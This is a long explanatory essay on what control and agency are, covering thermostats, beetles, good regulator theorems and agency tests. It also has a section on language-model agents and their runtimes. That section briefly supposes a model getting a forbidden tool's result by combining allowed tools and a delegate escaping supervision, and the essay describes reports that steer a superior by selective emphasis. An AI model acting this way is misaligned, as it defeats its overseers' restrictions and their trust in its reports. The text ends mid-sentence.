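The thermostat's empowerment, calculated for the rule it actually follows, is surprisingly zero. Because that rule is fixed and has no element of chance, anyone who knows the temperature readings so far can work out what the switch has done. Knowing the switch's positions as well therefore doesn't help predict the next reading. If the weather is unpredictable, the thermostat's plasticity is above zero, so by these measures all the influence runs from the room to the thermostat.

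Directed information measures what each side contributes that is not already predictable from the exchange so far, and a good thermostat's contributions are all predictable. We could restore the thermostat's empowerment by taking the maximum over every rule its switch might follow, but that number would be the same for a thermostat wired backwards.

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) shows what happens when an agent pursues plasticity alone. One test had two states, and the agent's actions mattered in only one of them. Under the policy that maximized plasticity, the agent left that state whenever it arrived there, and it ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In another test, one bridge led to a room where the agent could move freely and another led to a room where every action sent it to a random square, and the agent went to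 the random room.

That is a bad way to get control, but having no plasticity is bad too. Abel and colleagues show that any open-loop agent has zero plasticity. A heater that ignored every temperature reading would have none, so it couldn't adjust to a cold night. Plasticity also doesn't imply learning, since a thermostat can respond to the temperature without learning anything. The *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) warns that a high plasticity value may reflect only reactive control, and recommends reporting it together with some measure of how much the agent itself has changed.

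### Does the light direct the beetle?

A dung beetle's path depends on the light overhead, and Babcock and McShea conclude that the light directs the beetle. In their theory, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field, and the field directs the thing, never the reverse. A sunflower turns within the sun's light, and a cell in an embryo moves within a chemical gradient.

They have a good argument from prediction. We can't predict where a beetle will go from its anatomy, because nothing in its brain can supply new information about which way leads away from the dung. A beetle with a fixed map, or a fixed sequence of steps, could be lost after one stumble. In support, they cite the headshield experiment by Dacke and colleagues, in which beetles that couldn't see the sky couldn't get away from the pile.

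This experiment shows that beetles need the light to steer, but not that the light steers them. Similarly, a driver may leave the road when the windscreen fogs up, but that doesn't mean the road was controlling the car. On the feedback account, the light also doesn't count as a controller because it doesn't adjust itself to keep the beetle on course. And if two beetles leave the same pile in different directions at the same moment, the sky can't explain the difference because it is the same for both.

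Babcock and McShea still have a point, because beetles of one species in the polarizing filter experiment turned almost as far as the filter did. But a room's temperature follows the thermostat's dial just as closely, and we would normally say that the person who turns the dial controls the temperature. Similarly, the researchers had considerable control over where the beetles went because they turned the filter, whereas nobody turns the sky.

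Another of their examples is harder to fit with their view of the beetle. They say that a swimmer caught in a rip current does not control the movement away from shore, but a swimmer who heads out to sea to escape noisy children does, because the wants that direct the movement are inside the swimmer. But the noise guides this swimmer much as the light guides the beetle. They could reply that the beetle has some control too, since they grant that it controls the details of its movement while the light determines the overall path. It is still not clear why the swimmer, unlike the beetle, should count as controlling the overall path as well.

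Babcock and McShea apply the same reasoning to the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in straight runs separated by random tumbles. In a food gradient, its runs are longer where there is more food, so on average it moves towards the food. Outside a gradient, it still runs and tumbles but has no average direction. They say that the bacterium has more agency there, because no external field constrains it, and they compare it to a person who isn't subject to any law. They accept that it will starve, and think that agency, like many other biological properties, is most useful in moderation.

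A bacterium gains both plasticity and empowerment when it enters a food gradient. Its plasticity increases because the gradient gives it something to respond to. Outside the gradient, the concentration of food is the same everywhere, so the bacterium can't change the concentration it senses and has zero empowerment over it. Inside, it can raise the concentration by swimming one way and lower it by swimming the other. The trade-off between plasticity and empowerment allows both to increase because it only limits their total.

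Much of this disagreement comes from the weak sense of "control" that Babcock and McShea borrow from Skinner. In that sense the room controls the thermostat, as their theory also implies, since the thermostat sits inside a larger body of air. Both sides can accept that the light influences the beetle without correcting it.

### Generals, commanders and privates

The researchers with the filter controlled the beetles through the beetles' own steering. Similarly, a general tells a commander to take a hill, and the commander tells the privates how to get there. Benson-Tilsen calls it transmission when X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z.

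If the general picks a different hill, the privates end up on a different hill. If a bridge is down, the commander sends them across a ford and they end up on the same hill. So the general controls their destination and the commander controls their route. We don't have to divide a fixed quantity of control between them, because Benson-Tilsen sees no reason to think that control is conserved. If two people throw rocks at a window simultaneously, both cause it to break. (The limit that Abel and colleagues found applies to two systems' influence on each other, not to their influence on a third thing.)

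Benson-Tilsen distinguishes several ways of delegating. In criterial delegation, one element sets a criterion that another will apply when it is in control, as when an employer tells a recruiter to hire only people who speak French. In goal delegation, the criterion is an outcome to achieve, such as capturing a hill or keeping a room at 20°C. Cybernetic control is criterial delegation in which the delegate is mostly weaker than the delegator, although it must be better at something, or there would be no point in delegating. A thermostat, for example, can do much less than its owner but checks the temperature more consistently.

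A delegate of this kind often needs new instructions, so cybernetic control tends to involve continuing supervision. An ambitious delegate is harder to control this way, since escaping supervision would probably help it achieve whatever else it wants. Benson-Tilsen also says that asking a free person to do something isn't cybernetic control, because the person can refuse. A general who depends on the commander's goodwill therefore has less control than the chain of command suggests.

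Control weakens as it passes through subordinates, even loyal ones. If the commander carries out 90% of the general's orders, and the privates carry out 90% of the commander's, then 81% of the general's orders succeed, assuming that failures are independent and nobody corrects them. The channel also limits control. If the general can send only four different flag signals, each signal carries at most 2 bits, however many ways the commander can move the troops.

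Reports sent up the chain of command bring back the symmetry problem. Suppose the commander wants to attack the eastern hill and reports only the weaknesses of its defences. The general may then order an attack on that hill. The general still gives the order, but would have chosen the western hill if the commander had preferred it. In the choice of hill, the commander is controlling the general.

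### A language model and the program around it

AI agents built on language models have a chain of this sort inside them. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides such an agent into a learned model, which produces text, and an engineered program called the runtime, which turns the text into action. The name alludes to Descartes's division between mind and body. A typical agent works like this:

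1. The runtime gives the model a prompt containing the user's goal, the available tools and the results so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as a search engine.
3. The runtime reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The cycle repeats until the runtime's stopping condition is met.

The paper treats control as the mechanisms that connect prediction to action through feedback, correction and choosing between options. It calls control exogenous when these mechanisms are outside the model, for example in the runtime's permissions, memory format and rules for stopping or retrying. It calls control endogenous when the model has learned to do these jobs itself. The paper uses this distinction to compare three designs.

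| Design | Where control mostly sits | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | In people, institutions and a restrictive runtime | Help with planning and checking, without independent action | People may rely on bad advice or be persuaded by it |
| Cartesian agents | Split between the model and the runtime | Quick to build, and easy to monitor and restrict | Small changes to the runtime can alter behaviour, and errors build up over long tasks |
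| Integrated agents | In the model | Robust action where there is plenty of feedback | Harder to restrict or audit |

This replaces the question of which side is in control with a list of jobs, and different sides can control different jobs. That is an improvement, but the system that contains a rule doesn't always control the result. Suppose the runtime stops the agent whenever the model writes "finished". The stopping rule is in the runtime, but the model determines when the agent stops. If the runtime instead stops the agent after 50 steps whatever the model writes, the runtime controls the maximum length of the run.

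Bounded services raise the same problem as the commander's reports, because a model that has no power to act can still influence what people do by shaping their beliefs and the options they consider. People who routinely accept its advice may stop functioning as controllers. The runtime's control over the model is also imperfect, because everything passes between them as text or code. The model can't take account of a permission or a memory unless the runtime puts it into the prompt, and a seemingly superficial change in the prompt's format can change what the model does.

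*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will move into the model unless people deliberately resist this. When developers train models on the results of long sequences of tool use, the models can learn when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from mistakes. This is a forecast based on current training methods, not a measurement of how much control has already moved. Such a shift would make the agent harder to oversee even if the runtime kept all its rules. For example, the runtime might still forbid a particular tool, but the model could learn to get the same result with two allowed tools.

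## Does a controller need a model of what it controls?

An agent that can replace a forbidden tool with two allowed ones seems to know what its tools do, while a thermostat doesn't seem to know anything about heating. But if every controller, even a thermostat, had to contain a model of what it controls, then having a model might be what separates controllers from mere influences. Several theorems supposedly show that controllers need models, though the definition of "model" varies among them.

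### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these theorems comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The hunter's brain has to respond so that the shot hits, whatever angle the bird comes from and whichever way the wind blows. In general, a system's state S and a regulator's response R together determine an outcome Z. The best regulators make the entropy of Z as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these regulators always makes the same response to the same state.

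The proof starts with a regulator that, in a certain state, sometimes makes one response and sometimes another, with different outcomes. If it always made the response that leads to whichever outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would be more predictable and their entropy lower, so the original regulator wasn't one of the best. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* illustrates this with three equally likely states. A regulator that chooses at random in one of them gets one outcome 5/6 of the time and another 1/6 of the time, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If it always chooses the response that leads to the more common outcome, it gets that outcome every time and the entropy is zero.

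The second step deals with responses that lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random does no harm but adds unnecessary complexity, so the simplest regulator always uses the same one.

In the house with six kinds of weather, the best rule was to run the heater in the three coldest kinds. This rule assigns a switch position to each kind of weather, which is all that Conant and Ashby mean by a model. Yet they concluded that there could no longer be any question about whether the brain models its environment.

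*Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the theorem "correct but trivial". One reason to agree is that the proof assumes the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer anything. A device that only copied the state would count as a model of it.

A device that ignored the state could count too. Suppose a house has such thick walls that it is always 20°C inside with the heater on and 12°C with it off, whatever the weather. Leaving the heater on gives an entropy of zero. A switch that has jammed in the "on" position is therefore one of the simplest best regulators, and by this definition it is a model of weather that it can't detect. (A switch that has jammed in the "off" position does equally well.)

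Conant and Ashby didn't show that every good regulator is a model, even in their own sense of "model". They acknowledged that more complicated regulators could be just as successful without being models.

### A regulator that has to remember

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) first dropped the assumption that the regulator observes the state perfectly. His regulator has only some evidence about the state, and it maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. Its simplest best response then depends only on the probability of each state given the evidence. The regulator doesn't have to calculate these probabilities, though, because it might just look up the right response to each piece of evidence in a table.

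Wentworth therefore looked for conditions under which a regulator has to store a model. In his answer, evidence arrives in two stages, and the regulator has limited memory between them. For example, suppose a controller reads its instruments in the afternoon and decides at night whether to heat a greenhouse. A frost would do £100 of damage if the heating were off. Depending on the afternoon's readings, the chance of frost is 10%, 40% or 80%.

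If heating always costs £50 a night, the controller only has to remember whether the chance of frost was above 50%. But suppose the price can be either £50 or £20, and the controller learns which only at night. At £20, heating is worthwhile if the chance of frost is 40% but not if it is 10%, so the controller now has to remember which of the three probabilities it was. If memory is limited, the controller should forget everything else. For example, a north wind and a clear sky might both imply a 40% chance of frost, and the controller would have no reason to remember which it was.

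Wentworth proved that in such cases the regulator's memory must contain exactly the probabilities of the possible states, in some code or other. He needed four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. Information arrives in more than one stage, and the regulator has to keep some of it until it acts.
3. It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The later information can change the task in enough ways that any difference between the probabilities would matter for some version of the task.

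*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this line of work to cases where the state and the response don't fully determine the outcome.

Wentworth's result is about a model in a sense much closer to the ordinary one. However, the result doesn't apply to most thermostats, because their task stays the same and they can act on the current temperature without storing earlier ones. It also covers only part of what we usually expect from a model. The greenhouse controller has to store how likely a frost is, but the fact that heating protects the plants can be built into its rule for acting.

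### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a different result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham presented for linear systems in 1976. Roughly, the principle is that a controller can completely cancel a class of disturbances only if it contains something that can generate disturbances of that class.

The simplest example starts from the proportional heater, which left the room at 19.8°C instead of 20°C because it ran only when there was an error. The room's temperature is again x = u + d, the heating plus the temperature without heating. With an integrator, the error determines how fast the heating changes instead of how much heating there is:

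du/dt = k(r − x)

The output rises while the room is too cold, falls while it is too warm, and stays where it is when the room is at the reference value r. If d is constant, the error e = r − x follows

de/dt = −ke, so e(t) = e(0) × exp(−kt)

If k is 1 per hour and the weather suddenly gets 10 degrees warmer, the room is 10 degrees too warm at first, 3.7 degrees after an hour, and less than 0.1 degrees after five hours. The error eventually vanishes, whatever the size of the disturbance.

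An integrator can be called a model of a constant disturbance because both follow the same equation. A constant disturbance d obeys dd/dt = 0, and the integrator's output u obeys du/dt = 0 when the error is zero, so both can stay at any value indefinitely. The integrator can therefore hold whatever output cancels the disturbance, and the error adjusts the output until it reaches that value.

An integrator can't completely cancel a disturbance that keeps changing. If the outdoor temperature swings 5 degrees above and below its average every 24 hours, the same integrator leaves the room swinging by about 1.3 degrees each way. To cancel the swings completely, a controller that senses only the error needs a part that keeps oscillating on a 24-hour cycle even when there is no error, which is in effect a clock. While the room stays at exactly 20°C, nothing the controller senses is changing, but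 its output must keep changing to offset the weather, so it has to generate those changes itself.

But this applies only to perfect control. Raising k from 1 to 10 reduces the swings to about 0.13 degrees without a clock, and few people would notice swings that small.

A heater that measures the outdoor temperature doesn't need the clock either, because it reads the disturbance instead of reproducing it internally. Conant and Ashby thought this kind of regulation was superior. A cow's brain increases heat production if its blood cools, but the cow's skin also detects cold air and triggers a response before the blood has cooled. They argued that regulation by error can never be perfect, because an error has to happen first. That is true, but the integrator can then remove the error.

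### From models to beliefs

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out a more abstract version of the principle and examined its assumptions. The first is that the environment runs by itself, unaffected by the controller. The second is that the whole system always ends up in its target states and stays there. The third is that once the system is there, the controller's state changes in a way that no longer depends on what the controller senses.

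Given these assumptions, every state of the whole system corresponds to a state of the controller, and the two change in step. Baltieri and colleagues call this correspondence a model. In this sense, a 12-hour clock is a model of the 24-hour day. Three in the morning and three in the afternoon both correspond to 3 on the dial, and an hour after either, the hour hand points to 4.

This makes the controller a model of the whole system, including itself. To make it a model of the environment alone, earlier researchers assumed that each state of the environment occurs with only one state of everything else. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify. They also point out that many controllers break the third assumption. For example, a thermostat that keeps a draughty room between 19 and 21°C has to keep responding to the temperature even while it is within that range.

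They then proved that a controller with this kind of model can also be interpreted as having beliefs and updating them. The 12-hour clock at 3 "believes" that it is either 3 a.m. or 3 p.m., and an hour later it "believes" that it is either 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. This reasoning is very limited because the beliefs change with time but never in response to evidence.

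*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same four researchers, drops most of the earlier assumptions. It covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. An observer chooses which combined states of the agent and its environment are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good states that the combined system never leaves once inside. In each of its own states, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set.

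Suppose a simplified thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 21°C, turns it on at 19°C, and leaves it as it is at 20°C. The room then goes from 19 to 20 to 21°C and back again. Because the heater is on at 19°C and stays on as the room warms through 20°C, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20°C when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21°C when it is off.

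These beliefs change in a sensible way. If the room is at 19 or 20°C and the heater is on, then a minute later the room must be at 20 or 21°C. A reading of 21°C rules out 20°C. The thermostat then switches off and "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21°C, which is less precise than the evidence allows but still true. Virgo and colleagues proved that, in general, if the combined system never leaves the chosen set, the beliefs defined by that set never exclude the true state.

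Their theorem therefore applies to every good regulator, but only by setting a very low standard for having a model. A doorstop has only one state, so it always has the same "belief". They call its model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. The avalanche also meets the standard if an observer decides that a flattened village is good. The snow lying on the ruins is then a good regulator, because the village stays flat.

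The definition also treats the two sides almost identically, as Virgo and colleagues acknowledge. The room is at 19°C only when the heater is on, so we could just as well say that the room has beliefs about the thermostat. In their view, the observer chooses which side to call the agent and what to count as its goal. We can't use their theorem to determine which of two coupled systems is in control, because we have to decide that before applying it.

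### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) showed how to extract a model from an agent that can pursue many different goals. They assumed that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, that the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time, and that the agent can see the current state. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

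Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can work out an estimate P̂ for which

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method uses goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible results. For example, a sticky door might open 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. A researcher tells the robot that it succeeds if it rings a bell and the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or if it flashes a light and the door then opens more than k times. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A robot that is good at achieving its goals will therefore flash the light when k is 2 and ring the bell when k is 3. The researcher can infer from this switch that the door opens about three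 times in ten.

Each push counts as two steps, one for pushing and one for what the door does, and the signal counts as another, so this goal has 21 steps. With δ at 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the estimate for the door is within about 0.15 of the truth, or within about 0.05 if the agent can handle goals of 201 steps. The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the possible error at 201 steps is about 0.003, three times the probability, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about it. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the competence the theorem assumes.

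*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents that act partly at random. For the latter, the proof requires δ to be less than one half. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the bell and the light shows why. If it is otherwise competent, it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible robot, but its choice reveals nothing about the door. The paper also shows that the agent has to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

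In these theorems, a "model" is information that someone could extract from the agent's choices. The agent doesn't need a separate part that makes predictions, so even an enormous table listing an action for every goal and history would count as having a model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that "world model" is still an ambiguous term and that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing a model.

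The results also don't cover simple controllers. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is good only at goals it must reach with its next action, its behaviour need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities. A thermostat has only one kind of goal, and no one can give it a choice between complicated alternatives. We can infer the setting on its dial from its behaviour, but not how quickly the furnace warms the room.

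Richens and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one. The theorem is a good reason to doubt this for agents with many long-term goals. Brooks's claim still describes the thermostat well, because a thermostat can measure the temperature at any time and so doesn't have to predict it.

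### Knowledge without control

Having a model of something is not enough to control it. A weather forecaster has a much better model of the weather than a thermostat has of a room, but doesn't control the weather at all. Even a model of how one's own actions affect the world, which is the kind that Richens and colleagues recover, is not enough. The forecaster has that too, and knows that nothing they do will stop tomorrow's rain. Similarly, a prisoner may know exactly how to pick the lock on a cell but have no tools to do it.

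Having a model is therefore not sufficient for control. It also seems to be necessary only if "model" is defined so loosely that a doorstop or a jammed switch has one. A definition strict enough to exclude those would probably exclude the thermostat too.

Models matter more where feedback is unavailable. A gunner with only one shell has to know beforehand, from training or a printed table, how the angle of the barrel affects where the shell lands. The designer of a thermostat needs to know only that the furnace warms the room, and roughly how strongly and how fast, because the sensor will register whatever else changes the temperature.

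## Does a controller have to be an agent?

The designer of a thermostat wants the room to stay warm, but the thermostat itself presumably wants nothing. If control requires a want, as it does in Dennett's strong sense, we should say that whoever sets the dial controls the temperature with the thermostat. Engineers mostly say that the thermostat controls the temperature. If we follow them, we can use control to explain what an agent is.

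### Control in the service of an intention

The philosopher Joshua Shepherd worked out in unusual detail the view that starts from wants and intentions. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) says that agents exercise control when they use behaviour to serve a motivational state, such as an intention. An intention contains a plan, and the more closely the behaviour matches the plan, the more control the agent exercises.

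One match between intention and outcome isn't enough for control, though. Shepherd imagines Frankie, a hopeless batter who intends to hit a home run, shuts his eyes, swings hard and, by luck, hits one. His intention caused exactly what he intended, but he didn't control it, because he would almost certainly have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher or slightly faster. Shepherd therefore takes a person's degree of control to be their rate of success when they try to carry out the same intention across many different circumstances.

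Suppose Bill throws a dart at a bullseye in 100 such circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how close counts as success. Shepherd doubts that "Bill's total control" refers to anything precise. The choice of circumstances matters too. An amateur may do well in his own pub with his own darts and much worse elsewhere, whereas a professional does well nearly anywhere. A basketball player who usually makes 91% of his free throws may miss when the whole game depends on one.

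This account easily explains why the gunner who has only one shell has control. The gunner would hit the chosen target in nearly all similar circumstances, even though nobody can correct a shell in flight. The dice thrower is a harder case. Someone who intends to throw a six succeeds only one time in six, but someone who intends to throw anything except a six succeeds five times in six, and so seems to have a great deal of control. Shepherd's success rate includes successes that would have come just as often whatever the thrower intended.

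Shepherd does exclude successes that come about in the wrong way. In an example from Alfred Mele, a speaker intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator, and having this intention upsets the speaker so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over. Shepherd denies that the speaker controlled the glass's fall, because a trembling hand isn't among the normal causes of his success at such things.

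Shepherd also holds that nothing can be an agent unless it can control something. If only agents could have control, we would have to explain agency and control in terms of each other. But in *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) points out that he has never said that only agents have control. He accepts the usage of engineers and biologists, who say a system has control if we can model its behaviour in terms of goal-states and processes that drive the system towards them. A person's early visual system may control its own processing in this sense, although the person doesn't exercise that control. Shepherd wants to explain when control belongs to the agent as a whole, and he answers that the behaviour must serve an intention or some similar state of the agent. His view therefore allows a thermostat to have control without being an agent. Chin and colleagues take a stricter view, requiring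 a controller to set its own goals.

If agents are one kind of controller, a good test for agents might still help us recognise controllers in general. AI researchers have proposed several such tests.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

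Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intended only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse's best choice depends on both figures.

| Mouse goes the way it intends | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it tries right | Chance of cheese if it tries left |
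|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

An experimenter who doesn't know which part of this set-up is an agent can find out as follows:

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. For each variable, identify the mechanism behind it. These are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice, and the placing of the cheese.
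2. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. Its rule responds to changes in the ice and in the placing of the cheese, but neither of those responds to anything.
3. Disconnect variables to find out what the mouse's changes are for. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position matters only as a means. If its choice no longer affected its position, it would stop adapting to the cheese as well.
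4. Label the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal.

We can do the same with an avalanche, using the path of the snow and the damage to the village as variables. If the villagers strengthen their houses, the snow will do less damage but follow the same path. If they build a wall that turns the snow aside, the path does change, so we have to carry out the third step. Suppose the villagers first remove their houses, so that no path can do any damage, and then build the wall. The snow still turns aside, so the change in its path doesn't depend on the damage it would do, and the procedure correctly identifies no agent.

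A thermostat with a fixed rule also fails the test. Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making it colder. They add that the thermostat together with its designers does pass, because designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, they likewise count the training process as an agent but usually not the trained program, because its rule no longer changes.

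So the test is too strict to identify controllers. If the heater were reversed so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would lose control of the temperature, but it had control until then. Feedback protects the temperature against open windows and cold nights, neither of which changes the heater's effect. Kenton and colleagues require a system to adapt when that effect changes. A slightly more sophisticated thermostat could do this by detecting that the room cooled whenever the heater ran, and then reversing its own rule. It would be an agent by their definition, but on an ordinary day it would control the temperature no better than the original thermostat.

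An agent needn't control much, either. If we gave the weak air conditioner the same ability, it would pass the test, but the furnace would still keep the room at nearly 90°F. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which adopts the definition under the name "functional agency", notes that the AI community's conditions for agency are much looser than those for humans. Calling an air conditioner an agent would therefore fit the paper's use of the term.

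The procedure is more useful for separating goal-directed influence from side effects. Suppose a system that recommends content also shifts its users' opinions. Its developers score it on the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, and they hope this gives it no incentive to change anyone's mind. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if recommendations began to affect opinions differently. If the developers had fitted the model to past clicks, its predictions would change, and retraining would then produce different recommendations. On this reading, the system's influence on opinions is still goal-directed.

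### Goals as predictions

Changing what actions do is often impractical. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, need only a record of behaviour. They compare two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives a response to each input, while an agent description gives a goal and supposes that the system mostly takes the best route to it. Starting with even odds, they use Bayes' rule:

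P(agent) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

They tried this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the object's each move depended only on its previous move and on what was directly in front of it. In the agent descriptions, the object was heading for one of the balloons.

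| Behaviour | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it faced a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case of an agent. "If it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple, and they predict the same behaviour. Nobody is that unsure whether the thermostat controls the room, so the comparison must measure something other than control. It measures how compactly we can describe a system. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is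 far shorter than a list of its internal settings. A simple controller always has a short mechanical description, which counts against its being an agent.

Kenton and colleagues object that this method is based only on what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. Their own test avoids this error because it depends on what the rock would do in a wider pipe.

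MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does. In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. They consider mice with every possible level of skill at getting cheese, each behaving as randomly as that level allows, and pick the one that best predicts the real mouse. It also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Chance would give each direction a probability of one half, so the score is

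0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make it 0.19.) A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that ignores the cheese scores zero. A system also scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. The person who tries to throw anything except a six therefore scores zero, because trying doesn't change how often the die lands on six.

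In the house with six kinds of weather, a working thermostat scores the full 1 bit if all six are equally likely and the goal is a temperature between 18 and 22°C. Each kind of weather has one right switch position, and the thermostat always switches to it. A heater jammed in the "on" position is right in three kinds of weather and wrong in the other three, so it scores zero. We can treat the avalanche like the mouse. If villages were as often on the left of such valleys as on the right, and the snow always came down on the left, the snow would score zero for hitting villages.

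Unlike the other two tests, this one clearly separates the thermostat from the avalanche, but it wouldn't work as a definition of control. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, as does a thermostat wired backwards. MacDermott and colleagues mention this and suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. They also deliberately designed the score to stay the same when the value of every outcome is multiplied by a thousand, which creates a less obvious problem. An air conditioner that comes on exactly when it should can score the full bit even if it cools the room by only a fifth of a degree, because the score measures how consistently a system acts as the goal requires, not how much its actions achieve.

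The score also doesn't distinguish an end from a means. If the heating and the weather affect people's comfort only through air temperature, the thermostat must score at least as high for temperature as for comfort. Kenton and colleagues' third step could distinguish the end from the means by breaking the connection between temperature and comfort, but only in a system that adapts.

The result also depends heavily on which goals we allow. The jammed heater scores zero for keeping the house between 18 and 22°C, but 1 bit for making the house as warm as possible. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, if we allow a wide enough choice of goals, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally directed towards its own actions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes further conceptual and technical problems with their definition and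 concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### What the observer chooses

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agency in general. Abel and colleagues start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions (the interactional asymmetry), has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions.

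They take an example about boundaries from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Kenton and colleagues accept that the source of an action depends on which variables we include. They give the example of a learning program with two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action would bring and an actor that acts on those predictions. A detailed diagram of the program contains two agents, but a less detailed diagram contains only one.

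As with optimization, an observer can find a goal to fit anything, including a rock. Even with a sensible list of goals, a small change to the list can reverse the result. In one of Orseau and colleagues' trials, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When their agent descriptions allowed only one goal per journey, the odds favored the device description by about a trillion to one. When they allowed the goal to change on the way, the odds favored the agent description by about 700 trillion to one.

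The condition about adapting explains much of the disagreement over thermostats. A thermostat's switch moves when the temperature changes, but the rule that moves it stays the same, so whether the thermostat adapts depends on whether we look at the switch or the rule.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. Their argument does show that somebody has to make these choices, but they also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary. They mention that we might prefer the frame that best predicts or explains what a system does, and if that is a good reason to choose a frame, the choice isn't arbitrary.

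Control has some of this dependence. Whether the furnace is part of the controller depends on where we draw the boundary, and nothing counts as a controller until we specify a variable. But once we have made those choices, whether the system controls that variable is not up to us. Suppose a heater has jammed at an output that happens to keep a room at 20°C on an ordinary day. An observer can say that its goal is 20°C, but this won't make it raise its output when an open door cools the room, as the proportional heater did.

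Somebody still has to decide which disturbances to try and how much resistance is enough. Shepherd's rate of success needs a "well-selected" set of circumstances, by which he roughly means one that gives an interesting measure. A gunner who looks excellent in still air may look poor if we include gales. This choice seems harmless as long as people say which circumstances they mean, since the rate in each set is a matter of fact.

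### Authority over one's own rule

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, take the existence of a controller for granted and define agency as authority to change parts of that controller while it is running. They distinguish five levels:

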